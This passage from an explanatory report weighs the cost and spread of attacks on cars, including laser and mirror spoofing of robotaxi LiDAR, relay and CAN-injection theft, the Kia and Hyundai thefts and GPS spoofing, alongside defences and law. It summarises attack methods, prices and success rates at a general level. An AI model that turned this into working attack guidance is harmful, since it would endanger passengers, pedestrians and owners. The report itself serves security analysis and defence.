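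Estimating b for an attack requires its cost at several times and the number of uses up to each one. The studies of sensor attacks give single prices for different attacks. Jin's team needed less than $200 of equipment for most of its radio effects in 2024, and the mirrors in Yahia and colleagues' experiment cost about $60 in 2025. The 70% difference between $200 and $60 comes from the change of method, since mirrors were already cheap in 2024. A learning curve can't predict when somebody will think of a simpler method.

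The prices also leave out labour, as did all the papers that Apruzzese's team reviewed. Researchers may be more likely to mention a price when it is impressively low. The data support the claim that the materials for some sensor attacks are cheap, but they don't support a forecast of how fast the total cost is falling.

A car maker could collect better data by paying an independent team to repeat the same attack every year on both an unchanged car and the maker's newest model. The team would record its hours, equipment costs and failed attempts. Results for the unchanged car would show how much attackers had learned, and results for the newest model would show whether the maker's defences were keeping up with them.

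### Do attacks only get better?

Security specialists often say that attacks only get better, which is true if the target stays the same. An attacker can always use the best method already known, so a new method can lower the cost of success but never raise it. Laser attacks on LiDAR fit this pattern, since between 2020 and 2024 researchers gained much more control over the sensor's output.

But an attack can become more expensive or stop working when its target changes. Random pulse timing in newer LiDARs, for example, makes it harder to add false points. Zhang and colleagues list other limits on laser attacks, including the small number of points an attacker can control and the narrow range of angles from which the attack works. A sticker may no longer fool a sign-reading program after the maker retrains the program. In each case, the attacker has to pay part of F again.

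A change like this can also leave a seller of attack tools with a large loss. The seller in the earlier invented example needed 500 sales to recover $200,000. If the operator replaced its LiDARs after only 200 sales, the seller would have earned back $80,000 and lost $120,000. The buyers' devices would not work on cars with the new LiDARs. This risk discourages people from developing a kit, especially if one company controls most of the targets.

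A new sensor can stop one attack but not a simpler one. Random timing and recognisable pulses help a LiDAR reject light from an attacker's laser. But a mirror returns the LiDAR's own pulses, with the right timing and signature, so neither measure should stop a mirror attack. Yahia and colleagues suggest looking for returns that are too clean to have come from an ordinary surface, but have not yet built a system that does this.

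## How car theft and GPS attacks spread from experts to others

Nobody has documented an expert attack on a driverless car spreading to ordinary offenders. Car theft is a useful substitute because police and insurers have counted it for decades, and some thieves now use methods that once required specialists. False GPS signals are a useful contrast because the equipment became cheap, but ordinary offenders do not seem to have used it much.

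### Relay theft of keyless cars

A keyless car lets its owner leave the key in a pocket. The car sends a weak radio signal that only a key within a metre or two should receive, and it unlocks when the right key replies. In a relay theft, one thief holds a device near the key, and it exchanges signals with a second device beside the car. The car then behaves as if the owner were standing next to it.

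The idea of relaying signals was well known by 2011, but it was unclear whether it would work on modern cars. Francillon, Danev and Capkun (2011), in *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*, tested ten keyless systems, nine in cars and one in a laboratory, and the attack worked on all ten. Their equipment cost between $100 and $1,000, and it worked with the key up to 50 metres from the car and out of sight. Encryption didn't prevent the attack, because the devices passed on genuine messages without needing to decrypt them. The cars also kept running after they lost contact with the key, since cutting the engine in traffic would be dangerous. Thieves can exploit this safety feature, much as people with cones exploit the safety features of driverless cars.

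Thieves may already have had the same idea. One owner asked the team to test his second car because somebody had recently stolen a similar one, but the paper does not describe how the thief took it.

In the United States, security cameras recorded thieves opening cars with an unknown device in 2013, according to Insurance Business' *Carjacking device unmasked as relay attack*. At first the thieves took only the valuables inside. By late 2016 the National Insurance Crime Bureau, which investigates theft for insurers, was also receiving reports of thieves driving the cars away. The bureau bought a relay device from an overseas company through a security expert (Claims Journal, 2016). Engineers had developed the device so that car makers could test their own vehicles. The bureau tried it on 35 vehicles, opened 19 and drove away 18, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Crime Watchdog Reveals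 Mystery Device Used by Vehicle Thieves* (2016).

The first crimes may have followed the research by as little as two years, but only if the thieves in the 2013 videos were using relays. The bureau's experts believed that several kinds of device were on sale to thieves. In 2017, West Midlands Police in England released a video of what they believed was the first relay theft caught on camera. The theft took about a minute (Euronews, 2017).

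Over the next few years the method became common in Britain. In the 2022/23 Crime Survey for England and Wales, offenders had manipulated the signal from a remote locking device in 40% of vehicle thefts, according to Police Professional's *Electronic devices used in vehicle thefts to be banned*. The Independent's *Why keyless cars are easy pickings* gives 58% for the following year, about four times the share in 2018–19. The BBC's *Keyless car theft devices used by criminals sell for £20k online* reports that police record more than 100,000 vehicle thefts a year, so 58% would be roughly 58,000 thefts. This estimate is rough because the survey and the police count thefts differently, and "manipulated" includes jamming a signal as well as relaying it.

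Other widely quoted figures are weaker evidence. In the Netherlands, 59% of the passenger cars stolen in 2025 had keyless entry, according to Help Net Security's *Thieves can pull off keyless car theft in under a minute* (2026). But thieves can steal a keyless car without a relay, and the share would rise as keyless entry became standard even if nobody used one. A British tracking company says that 93% of the stolen cars it recovered were taken without the owner's key. Dagens PS's *Tjuven öppnar din nyckellösa bil på en minut utan nyckel* attributes all of these thefts to relays, although the figure covers any method that does not need the key.

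The skill needed to carry out a relay theft has fallen much further than the price of the equipment. Autocar's *Crackdown on websites selling devices for keyless car thefts* found relay devices on sale from £100, which is similar to the lowest cost of the researchers' equipment in 2011. The researchers had to design and build their devices, whereas a buyer only has to learn where to stand when using one. A doorbell camera in Wolverhampton recorded thieves arriving, finding the signal and leaving with the car in two minutes.

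Owners can block a relay attack by keeping the key in a metal-lined case, as Francillon and colleagues recommended in 2011, and some makers now supply keys that stop responding when left still. But the German motoring club ADAC has tested more than 800 keyless vehicles and found only about 15% adequately protected, according to Help Net Security. The tests have run for years, so newer models may do better.

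### Theft through the car's internal network

Researchers learned about another method only after thieves had used it on one of them. Ian Tabor, who works on car security, found damage to his Toyota RAV4, and a few weeks later thieves took the car. *The CAN Injection attack* (Tindell, 2023) describes how Tabor checked the car's fault records remotely and suspected that somebody had tampered with the network connecting its computers. He found devices for doing this on sale on the dark web and bought one, which was disguised as a Bluetooth speaker. He and Ken Tindell, an engineer, then worked out what it did.

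The car encrypts the radio messages between its key and its receiver, but its computers accept messages on the internal wiring without checking where they came from. A thief who can reach the wiring can therefore make the car behave as if the right key were present.

The device thieves used cost up to $5,400 but contained only about $10 of components, according to The Drive's *Shadetree Hackers Are Stealing Cars by Injecting Code Into Headlight Wiring*. Buyers paid for knowledge that someone else had spent time acquiring, and for the chance to steal cars worth far more than the device. Autocar found similar devices priced from £2,500 to £30,000, covering most makes and models.

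Even expensive tools can pay for themselves quickly. Slashdot's *Car Thieves Arrested After Using $27,000 Game Boy Device* describes a British case from 2021 in which three men used a $27,000 device disguised as a handheld games console to steal five Mitsubishi cars worth $245,000 in total. The device may have used a different method, but the economics are similar. It cost $5,400 per stolen car, and the cars were worth $49,000 each on average, although thieves rarely get the full value. A tracking specialist told the BBC that gangs lend such devices to each other and could be stealing ten cars a week. At that rate, a device costing €25,000, the highest price the BBC found, would cost less than €50 per car over a year.

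Nobody seems to have published the number of victims or the date of the first theft. Tindell (2023) argues in *CAN Injection* that thieves turned to the internal network because owners had learned to block relay attacks. This is plausible, but the crime survey suggests that thieves were still manipulating key signals in most thefts in 2023–24, so the new method probably added to relay theft more than it replaced it. The new method also takes more effort. Steve Launchbury of Thatcham Research, a British organisation funded by insurers, told Autocar that thieves were cutting through the outside of cars to reach the wiring.

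The weakness was public long before criminals, or the people who supply them, turned it into a product. In 2011 Francillon and colleagues cited research showing that somebody with access to a car's internal network could control its brakes and lights, and noted that a relay attack could provide that access. In 2015 Miller and Valasek sent commands over the Jeep's internal network.

Tindell says that car makers could protect existing vehicles by updating the software so that the computers check each message. Makers would then have to create, distribute and store secret keys for all those computers, which is a large task. There are no figures on whether anything has slowed this kind of theft.

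### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The thefts of Kias and Hyundais in the United States involved no research or special device. Most modern cars have an immobiliser, which prevents the engine from starting without the right electronic key. In model year 2015, immobilisers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia model lines, compared with 96% of other makers', according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses US insurers' claims data.

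Before 2020, theft claims for Hyundais and Kias were close to the national average of under three per 1,000 insured vehicles a year. They began to rise in mid-2020. The institute first reported the increase in December 2021, and the trend then spread to more states and model years. For the cars that the makers later identified as needing a fix, the rate in some months exceeded 37 claims per 1,000 insured vehicles a year. These claims also cover stolen parts and belongings, so they overstate the number of stolen cars.

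IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) says that instructional videos on social media started the trend. The institute's later analysis attributes the rise in thefts only partly to the videos, but the timing is hard to explain without them. Some of the vulnerable cars were 2011 models, and they had not become easier to steal by 2020. A general crime wave does not explain the rise either, because the theft rate across all makers stayed fairly flat from 2019 to 2024. More people had apparently learned how to steal these cars.

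The thieves exploited the absence of a standard part and didn't need to know anything about radio. The software fix accordingly lets the car start only with a key in the ignition. The Independent describes the trend in an article about keyless theft, which wrongly implies that the videos taught people to copy a key's signal.

Hyundai and Kia introduced the software fix in February 2023. Among eligible cars, those with the fix had 46% fewer theft claims in 2023 and 2024 than those without it, and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole vehicle. The analysis adjusts for factors such as the state, the model and the driver's age, but some of the difference may still come from the owners' behavior, since those who arrange an update may also be more careful about where they park.

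Thefts of cars without the update also fell, especially in late 2024, which makes the effect of the fix harder to judge. If thieves avoided both kinds of car because they could not tell which had the update, the fix prevented more thefts than the 46% figure reflects. But some of the decline would have happened without the fix if the videos had become less popular. By December 2024, the theft rate for all eligible cars was about 70% below its 2023 peak, though still 10 to 11 claims per 1,000, more than three times the national average.

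### False GPS signals

GPS receivers calculate their position from faint satellite signals, and civilian signals carry no proof of where they came from. *Assessing the Spoofing Threat* (Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues, 2008) credits researchers at Argonne National Laboratory with a successful spoofing attack, which uses fake GPS signals, in 2002. *GPS Spoofing* (Schneier, 2008) relays an account of early work in which an attacker half a mile from a lorry could override its GPS. *GPS Spoofing Countermeasures* (Warner and Johnston, 2003) warned that nobody was using any method to detect such attacks.

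Early attackers could use a signal simulator, a laboratory instrument for testing receivers. In 2008 a modern one cost up to $400,000, although anyone could rent one for less than $1,000 a week. Humphreys and colleagues built a portable spoofer from about $1,500 of ordinary components. They started with receiver software that had already taken hundreds of hours to develop, and three experienced developers each spent about 40 hours on the additional software. At an assumed $100 an hour, the additional work would have cost $12,000, eight times as much as the components.

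The team tested the spoofer on recorded signals because broadcasting false ones would have broken US law. The team thought this kind of attack was unlikely at the time because nobody could buy such a device, but warned that the software might one day be available to download. Logan Scott, a specialist in satellite navigation, had already raised this possibility in 2003. According to Humphreys, Scott argued that building a spoofer was hard but that running a downloaded one would take little skill.

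By 2018 this had largely come true. In *All Your GPS Are Belong To Us*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues used open-source software and about $223 of equipment to control a phone's GPS position from up to 50 metres away, though every attempt at 60 metres failed. They calculated false positions that made the phone's directions fit the real streets, so that a driver told to turn right would find a right turn ahead. In a driving simulator, 38 of 40 participants followed the false directions to the wrong destinations. The team also tested the attack on a real road, but only on their own car.

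The cost of a GPS spoofer fell about 85% in ten years, from $1,500 to $223, partly because the later device used a cruder attack. The 2008 spoofer was designed to align its signals with the real ones and take over gradually to avoid detection. Zeng and colleagues say that a smooth takeover needs costly specialised hardware, and they deliberately used cheaper methods.

Most of the well-known cases from those years were still demonstrations. Zeng and colleagues mention a drone in 2012 and a yacht in 2013 as examples of real attacks, but Humphreys' group staged both as experiments. Offenders mostly chose jamming, which drowns out the real signal instead of imitating it. *Spoofing Civil GPS-Based Timing* (Humphreys, 2010) describes spoofing as harder and more expensive than jamming. According to TechRadar's *Why a commercial GNSS test bed could help*, a portable jammer costs a few hundred pounds,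 and some lorry drivers use one to hide from their employers' tracking systems. In 2013 a driver doing this in New Jersey interfered with Newark airport's equipment. Car thieves also use jammers to stop owners from tracing stolen cars. Both groups only need to block the signal, so a jammer is enough, just as a cone is enough to stop a robotaxi.

False GPS signals are now common in some regions. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, aircraft and ships around the Black Sea, the Baltic and the eastern Mediterranean have often reported false positions. Because the most likely source is military transmitters, these reports are poor evidence of what an ordinary offender with $223 to spend would do. Attempts by such offenders are also hard to count, because a receiver that accepts a false signal doesn't warn its owner.

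### Whether research or crime came first

| Technique | First public demonstration | First known criminal use | Cost and skill | Known victims | What slowed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay theft | 2011, by researchers | Possibly 2013; 2016 for driving cars away | From $100 plus expert work in 2011; later from £100 ready-made, with little skill | Perhaps 58,000 a year in England and Wales, including other signal methods | Shielded keys and keys that stop responding |
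| Internal network | 2023, after thieves had used it | Before 2023 | About $10 of parts; finished devices £2,500–£30,000, with some skill | No count | No measured slowdown |
| Kia and Hyundai thefts | Videos on social media, around 2020–21 | Around 2020 | Almost no cost or skill | Over 37 claims per 1,000 vulnerable cars a year at the peak | Software fix, and perhaps fading interest |
| False GPS signals | 2002 or earlier, by researchers | Unclear for ordinary offenders | Up to $400,000 for a simulator; $1,500 plus expert work in 2008; $223 in 2018 | No count | Jamming was easier and often enough |

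Researchers publicly demonstrated relay attacks and GPS spoofing before criminals were known to use them, while criminals were first with the internal-network device and the Kia and Hyundai thefts. But this order does not show that relay thieves learned from the 2011 paper. The device that the US insurers' bureau bought was built by engineers to test cars, so the knowledge could have reached thieves through the industry instead.

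The delays also vary too much to support a forecast. Relay theft took between two and six years to go from a published paper to a theft caught on camera, and about 12 years to account for much of British car theft. With GPS, 16 years passed between the Argonne attack and the $223 device, and even then ordinary offenders showed little visible interest. Thieves hardly used the weakness in the Kias and Hyundais for about nine years, then claims rose more than tenfold in roughly three years.

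These four cases are a small sample, and because all of them are famous, they probably make it seem more common for attacks to spread than it is. Relay theft is easy to find because it spread, but a laboratory attack that no criminal ever tried does not appear in police statistics.

Relay and network devices spread far beyond the experts who developed them, but largely to professional criminals, and only the Kia and Hyundai method clearly reached amateurs. Richard Billyeald of Thatcham Research told the BBC that car theft in Britain had moved from opportunists to organised gangs who steal to order.

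A new technique does not necessarily lead to more crime overall, because thieves may use it on cars they would otherwise have stolen another way. US vehicle thefts fell from over a million in 2023 to about 850,000 in 2024, according to The Independent, and reached their lowest level in decades in 2025 (Walford, 2026, *Vehicle Theft Declines But–Still Be Careful*).

### Profit, price and ready-made tools

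Low prices alone cannot explain these differences. Thieves bought network devices costing thousands of pounds, even though the GPS spoofer cost only $223. A drop in price did not trigger the Kia and Hyundai thefts either, since those cars had been cheap to steal for years.

The availability of ready-made tools explains more of the spread. Few thieves could design the equipment needed for relay and network thefts, so those methods could spread widely only after someone sold it. But the GPS spoofer was also close to ready-made, because its software was free to download. The Kia and Hyundai method was simple enough to learn from a video.

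Profit best explains why criminals bought the expensive devices. Selling one stolen car might cover the price of a device, and demand from thieves gave suppliers a reason to develop tools for more car models. Most offenders can't earn comparable income from a GPS spoofer. The fishing captain in Humphreys and colleagues' 2008 paper is an exception, since he spoofs his own boat's monitoring unit to fish in forbidden waters, but the market for that is small.

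The Kia and Hyundai thefts show that people will steal cars without expecting a profit when the method costs almost nothing. Many of the thieves were joyriding, and some posted videos of themselves, so their reward was partly fun and attention. In the earlier inequality, joyriders had a smaller gain, g, than organised thieves, who accepted a high cost, c, to get a car they could sell, but the joyriders' c was close to zero.

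### How far the comparison applies to robotaxis

Someone who deceives a robotaxi's sensors usually gains nothing to sell, so relay and network theft are poor guides to how sensor attacks would spread. That could change if attackers found a way to profit from sensor attacks, such as extortion or diverting a valuable vehicle. Zeng and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use false GPS signals to steal a self-driving car, but they did not test their attack on one. A robotaxi that also checks its position with LiDAR and a stored map should be harder to misdirect than a driver following a phone's directions.

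The Kia and Hyundai thefts are a closer match for coning. Both methods cost almost nothing, spread through social media, and appeal to people who aren't trying to make money. Coning has been on TikTok since 2023 without any known wave of a similar size, although nobody counts the incidents. One reason may be that coning only stops a robotaxi and doesn't provide a car to drive, as theft does. The comparison still suggests that street attacks could increase quickly without any new technology if enough people came to find them entertaining.

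Robotaxis also record better evidence of crimes against them than most stolen cars do. A relay thief breaks no glass, and the owner may have nothing but doorbell footage of a masked figure. Waymo's cars film their surroundings from several angles, which raises the chance of punishment, p in the cost formula, if the authorities act on the footage. Prosecutors in San Francisco brought charges over the tyre slashings that the cars filmed, but prosecutors in Denver have not charged anyone so far.

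Privately owned cars and robotaxis differ most clearly in how fast their owners can fix a weakness. Hyundai and Kia had to persuade millions of separate owners to get the update. By December 2024, 22 months after its release, only 41% of the eligible Hyundais in the institute's data had it. If owners continued at that pace, half of the vulnerable cars would still lack the fix about two and a half years after its release. In Allodi and colleagues' formula for how long an attack tool stays useful, that pace gives a λ of about 0.29 per year, compared with 4.6 in the earlier software example. A robotaxi operator can install an update across its whole fleet once it has tested it, without having to persuade individual owners.

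This advantage applies only to weaknesses that software can fix. Most of the keyless cars ADAC tested were still vulnerable to an attack researchers had published years earlier, partly because the protection may require a new key or new radio hardware. A robotaxi operator would have a similar problem if it needed to replace thousands of LiDARs.

A fix can also change what offenders do without making them stop. Hyundais and Kias with the update had 50% more vandalism claims than those without it, possibly because thieves damaged them while failing to steal them. In Sweden, car thefts fell by 21% in the first half of 2026 while thefts of car parts rose by 28%, according to Dagens PS, although the two trends may have separate causes. If robotaxis could drive away from people who put cones on them, some of those people might slash the tyres instead.

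## How makers, operators and the law make attacks more expensive

Defences can raise different parts of the average cost of an attack, F/n + v + pL. Better sensors and software mostly raise F, the development cost, because attackers have to replace a method that has stopped working. Operators can raise v, the time and effort each use takes. Cameras, police and courts can raise pL, the average cost of punishment. Coning has no development cost, so better sensors do little to make it more expensive.

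### LiDAR pulses that are harder to imitate

Randomly timing a lidar's pulses makes it hard for an attacker to place false points accurately. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on several sensors in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*. The false points were typically off by 1.5 metres on the sensor with the least randomness and by 33 metres on another. The researchers then simulated a false car with matching errors in its points. Random timing reduced the rate at which five detection programs accepted the false car from 80% to 100% of cases to averages of between 16% and 34%.

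The benefit depended heavily on the detection software. When the team trained one program on driving data published by Waymo, random timing cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 16%. When they trained the same program on nuScenes, another public dataset, it still detected the false car every time. That version could recognise a car from as few as 10 points, which helps it find real cars that are mostly hidden but also makes it easy to fool.

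Some LiDARs instead give their pulses a signature by sending them in pairs with a particular gap and ignoring light that arrives with a different one. On the sensor that Sato's team tested, this made attacks that add false cars only 3% less successful on average, but it worked much better against flooding, which erases real objects. In a simulator, Baidu's Apollo software drove at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards a parked car. With a random-timing LiDAR, it crashed in all 10 runs when the flooding began 17 metres or more from the parked car, but it never crashed with a LiDAR that used the signature.

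A stronger attack has since overcome such signatures. Flooding gets past a signature only when two attack pulses happen to have the right gap between them. Firing faster makes this more likely, but it overheats the laser. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, timed their pulses to the LiDAR's sweep and let the laser cool in between. They could then fire more than 25 times as fast as before, and they erased at least 96% of the points in the targeted area on three commercial LiDARs.

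The team also tried this on a car that a person drove at 60 km/h (37 mph) towards a pedestrian. The attack hid the pedestrian completely from the LiDAR software at distances over 40 metres. At 20 to 30 metres it succeeded half the time, but the software missed the pedestrian about as often at that range without an attack. The signature still made the attack more expensive. The attackers had to know the sensor's scan timing, detect its light from far away and aim at a moving car, using equipment that the team calls costly.

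A more complicated signature would be harder for an attacker to match, but eye safety limits the laser's power. Splitting the same power among N pulses reduces a LiDAR's range by a factor of roughly √N, so four pulses instead of one would cut a 200-metre range to about 100 metres.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) describes a lidar that keeps to two pulses but varies their relative strength as well as the gap between them. Both pulses travel the same path and lose the same share of their light, so a pair sent at strengths of 5 to 3 should return in the same ratio. An attacker's pair with the right gap but the wrong ratio fails the check. Under a flooding attack, the lidar kept 73% of its measurements with this check and none without it.

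That result comes from an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away. The team scanned the scene at two laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards, so the chip has not yet done this in real time. The test also used the original flooding attack rather than the faster one that defeated earlier signatures. An operator would need new LiDARs to use the method.

Software cannot easily repair the damage afterwards because flooding leaves the points almost random. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) proposes reconstructing the scene from a fuller record of the returning light. None of these methods would stop an attacker who had already put malicious software inside the LiDAR, the threat that *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines. The usual protection against that is to have the sensor run only software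 signed by its maker.

### A filter for mirrors

These pulse defences do not work against mirror attacks. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that deletes mirror phantoms before the car's other software receives them. Three of its five authors also worked on the original mirror attack.

MirrorGuard first looks for large, flat, upright surfaces. A mirror is opaque, so a point that seems to lie behind one cannot have come straight back to the LiDAR. The program also checks brightness, because the light loses strength at the mirror both on the way out and on the way back. In the real recordings, the phantoms were 14 to 17% as bright as other surfaces at the same distance. If the evidence persists over several scans, the program removes the points.

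On nine recordings from the mirror experiments, the MirrorGuard filter removed 96.31% of the phantom vehicle's points and only 483 of the 22.9 million other points. In a simulator, a car running Autoware stopped for the phantom in all 20 drives without the filter and in none of 20 with it. In separate runs with another car behind, the following car hit the braking car in all five runs without the filter and never with it.

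The team also considered an attacker who knows exactly how MirrorGuard works and makes the phantom brighter. At about twice the recorded brightness, MirrorGuard still removed 89.3% of the phantom's points from the recordings. Such an attacker may struggle to find something bright enough to reflect. A white car parked beside the road looked bright to people, but to the LiDAR its reflection was only 0.135 times as bright as its surroundings.

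The filter delays suspicious points while it checks them. They reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for other points, and a car at 30 km/h (19 mph) travels 6.1 metres in 0.73 seconds. When the team simulated a real pedestrian next to a phantom, the filter deleted up to 7.2% of the pedestrian's points.

MirrorGuard does not cover curved or moving mirrors. It does not cover mirrors that hide a real object either, which was the other half of the original attack. Shop windows and wet roads also reflect light, but on two ordinary city recordings the filter removed nothing from the car's path. Those recordings contained only 459 scans, probably less than a minute of driving. Nobody has yet tested the filter in a moving car on a road.

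### Comparing the sensors

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that checks between sensors fail if the attacker can falsify both sources, as Khan and Hasan did in their simulation. The paper suggests using either hardware that proves nobody has altered a sensor's output, or sensors that have to be attacked in different ways. That hardware would not stop attacks with a laser or a mirror, because they falsify the light reaching the sensor without tampering with its output.

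Better software for a single sensor also helps. Feldman and colleagues built a program that removes emergency-light flare from camera images and runs a specially trained detector alongside the original. With two detectors, it raised the average confidence for cars by 0.20 and the lowest scores by 0.33. They tested it on online videos, not in a car.

The car must also respond when its sensors disagree. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues recommend that it detect the random pattern that flooding produces and slow down. Slowing down could prevent a crash, but an attacker who only wanted to delay the car would still succeed.

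### What a fleet-wide update can fix

An operator could add a filter such as MirrorGuard to every compatible car without changing the hardware. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack costs $200,000 to develop and people use it 10 times a day. If the operator blocks it after 30 days, the development cost is about $667 for each of the 300 uses, compared with $20 each if people had used it 10,000 times.

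An operator can update its whole fleet at once, but first it has to notice the attack, find the cause and check that the new software does not create a worse problem. For example, retraining sign-reading software to resist one sticker must not make it miss ordinary signs.

Coning has no equivalent fix. If an update made cars ignore cones, they would drive into real roadworks. A narrower update might let a car recognise that a cone on its bonnet does not mark a construction site, but the cone could still block a sensor or fall under a wheel. Cones placed on the road, as in Denver, look the same whether a road worker or a vandal put them there.

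### What operators can do on the street

Remote staff can speak to passengers, call the police and send a crew. Faster help reduces what the attacker gains, because the car blocks the street for less time, but it does little to make the attack more expensive.

Operators can also suspend service in an area, as Waymo did during the Los Angeles protests and after the mass order near Coit Tower. This protects the cars, but customers there can't get rides, and a protester who wants robotaxis off the streets may count the suspension as a success.

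The chance of punishment is roughly the chance that a camera records the attacker, multiplied by the chances that the operator reports the attack, the police identify the person, and a court convicts. In Denver, Waymo reported about 23% of the incidents to the police. With invented figures of 100% for recording and 50% each for identification and conviction, the chance of punishment would be about 6% per attack. Reporting every incident would raise it to 25%.

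A driverless car's cameras can be of little help to a passenger after an attack. In May 2026, two people attacked a Waymo for about 10 minutes and shattered the windscreen while San Francisco passenger Sherman Watson sat in the front passenger seat. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Waymo refused to give Watson the video. The police classed the attack as "malicious mischief" and could not seek a warrant for the footage unless Waymo wanted to press charges.

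Waymo can also sue attackers itself. In 2024 it sued two people in San Francisco, accusing one of slashing its cars' tyres and the other of deliberately driving into one. A civil court requires less proof than a criminal one and can award damages for a car's time out of service. But many vandals could not pay for a burned robotaxi, or even a new windscreen.

### Should the car drive away?

Watson could neither sound the horn nor get customer service to move the car. Doug Fulop was one of the three passengers trapped in January 2026. Waymo's support staff told his group to stay inside, while some onlookers cheered the attacker on. "This can't be the policy to be trapped there," he told The New York Times, as quoted by SFist. He has stopped using Waymo at night.

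Another passenger, Anders Sorman-Nilsson, drew the opposite conclusion after five people on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, banged on the windows and tried to open the doors. He felt safer than he would have with a taxi driver, because the cameras were recording and a frightened driver might have urged him to hand over his wallet or phone. A stationary car can protect passengers if its doors and windows hold, but Watson's windscreen failed.

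A car programmed to move more readily near people is harder to trap but more likely to hurt someone. The main difficulty is that attacks are much rarer than ordinary encounters. Suppose a fleet has a million close encounters with harmless people for every 100 attacks, and its software recognises 90% of the attacks and mistakes one in 1,000 harmless encounters for an attack. The cars would drive away from 90 attackers and about 1,000 harmless people.

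The table uses these invented figures and assumes that one in 500 such moves injures somebody. In the last row, a remote worker must approve each move, and approves 90% of correct moves and 5% of mistaken ones.

| Rule | Attacks escaped, out of 100 | Mistaken moves | People the car injures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Software decides | 90 | 1,000 | 2.2 |
| Remote worker approves | 81 | 50 | 0.3 |

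Human approval makes the trade-off much better in this example, but it takes time, and the worker may not see everything beside the wheels. It would also change the role of Waymo's remote staff, who currently advise the car. The table leaves out injuries that attackers cause to trapped passengers, which are the main reason to drive away. Without real figures for these injuries and for mistaken moves, nobody can calculate the best rule.

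The rule would also change how people behave. Some attackers might step aside if they expected the car to move, but others might hold on to it or climb onto the bonnet. Pedestrians who now trust a robotaxi to wait would have to be more careful. A human driver who hurts an attacker while escaping can plead self-defence for that one decision, but a company would have to justify a rule written in advance for thousands of cars.

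A car could first try safer options, such as sounding its horn, reversing if the road behind is clear, or leaving before a crowd closes in. A passenger alarm could alert a remote worker sooner, though a nervous or malicious passenger could misuse it. Barmann reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has called for a "prove it before you deploy it" approach to how robotaxis handle major traffic problems. Regulators could apply the same principle to any escape feature by requiring tests with dummies around the car before it carries passengers.

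### What the law requires of makers

UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing cyber risk during a vehicle's development, production and the years after sale. They must renew the certificate at least every three years. They must also watch for new attacks, respond to them and report to the approval authority at least once a year.

The regulation covers threats to a vehicle's electrical and electronic components, which plausibly include false signals to a LiDAR, but not cones. The related standard, ISO/SAE 21434, treats sensor integrity as part of a maker's work but does not specify how to detect false data, according to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*. The regulation applies in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, but the United States has not adopted it, so it does not bind Waymo's fleet in American cities.

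### What the police can charge

Laws against theft devices let the police act before anyone steals a car. In England and Wales, the older offence of going equipped for theft applies only away from home, and prosecutors must prove what the item was for. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, makes it an offence to possess, make, import or supply an electronic device in circumstances that suggest somebody will use it to steal a vehicle or its contents. The maximum sentence is five years, and the accused has a defence if they did not intend or suspect such a use.

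This raises the risk for sellers as well as thieves, but an offence about theft would not cover a laser kit for stopping robotaxis. Britain's Laser Misuse (Vehicles) Act 2018 does not fit well either, because it covers laser beams that dazzle or distract a person in control of a vehicle, and a driverless car has no such person.

Blocking a car without damaging it is hard to prosecute as vandalism, because vandalism laws depend on damage. In California, vandalism is a minor offence unless the damage reaches $400, at which point prosecutors can charge it as a felony. If an egg washes off, the only losses may be the cleaning bill and the lost fares, which is why Denver prosecutors at first saw no crime.

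Other offences do not require damage. Colorado prohibits obstructing a street, but only if the obstruction makes the street impassable, or unreasonably inconvenient or hazardous to use. A cone in front of one Waymo may not do this, because other traffic may still have room to pass. The state also prohibits tampering with someone's property to inconvenience or annoy them. This could cover putting a cone on the bonnet, but perhaps not placing cones around a car without touching it. If a passenger is inside, prosecutors could also consider whether the offender unlawfully confined them.

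A civil court order may work better against someone who keeps coming back. If a judge ordered the Denver man to stay away from Waymo's cars, the court could punish him for contempt the next time he blocked one, even if he didn't damage it. The order would not apply to other people who use cones to stop the cars.
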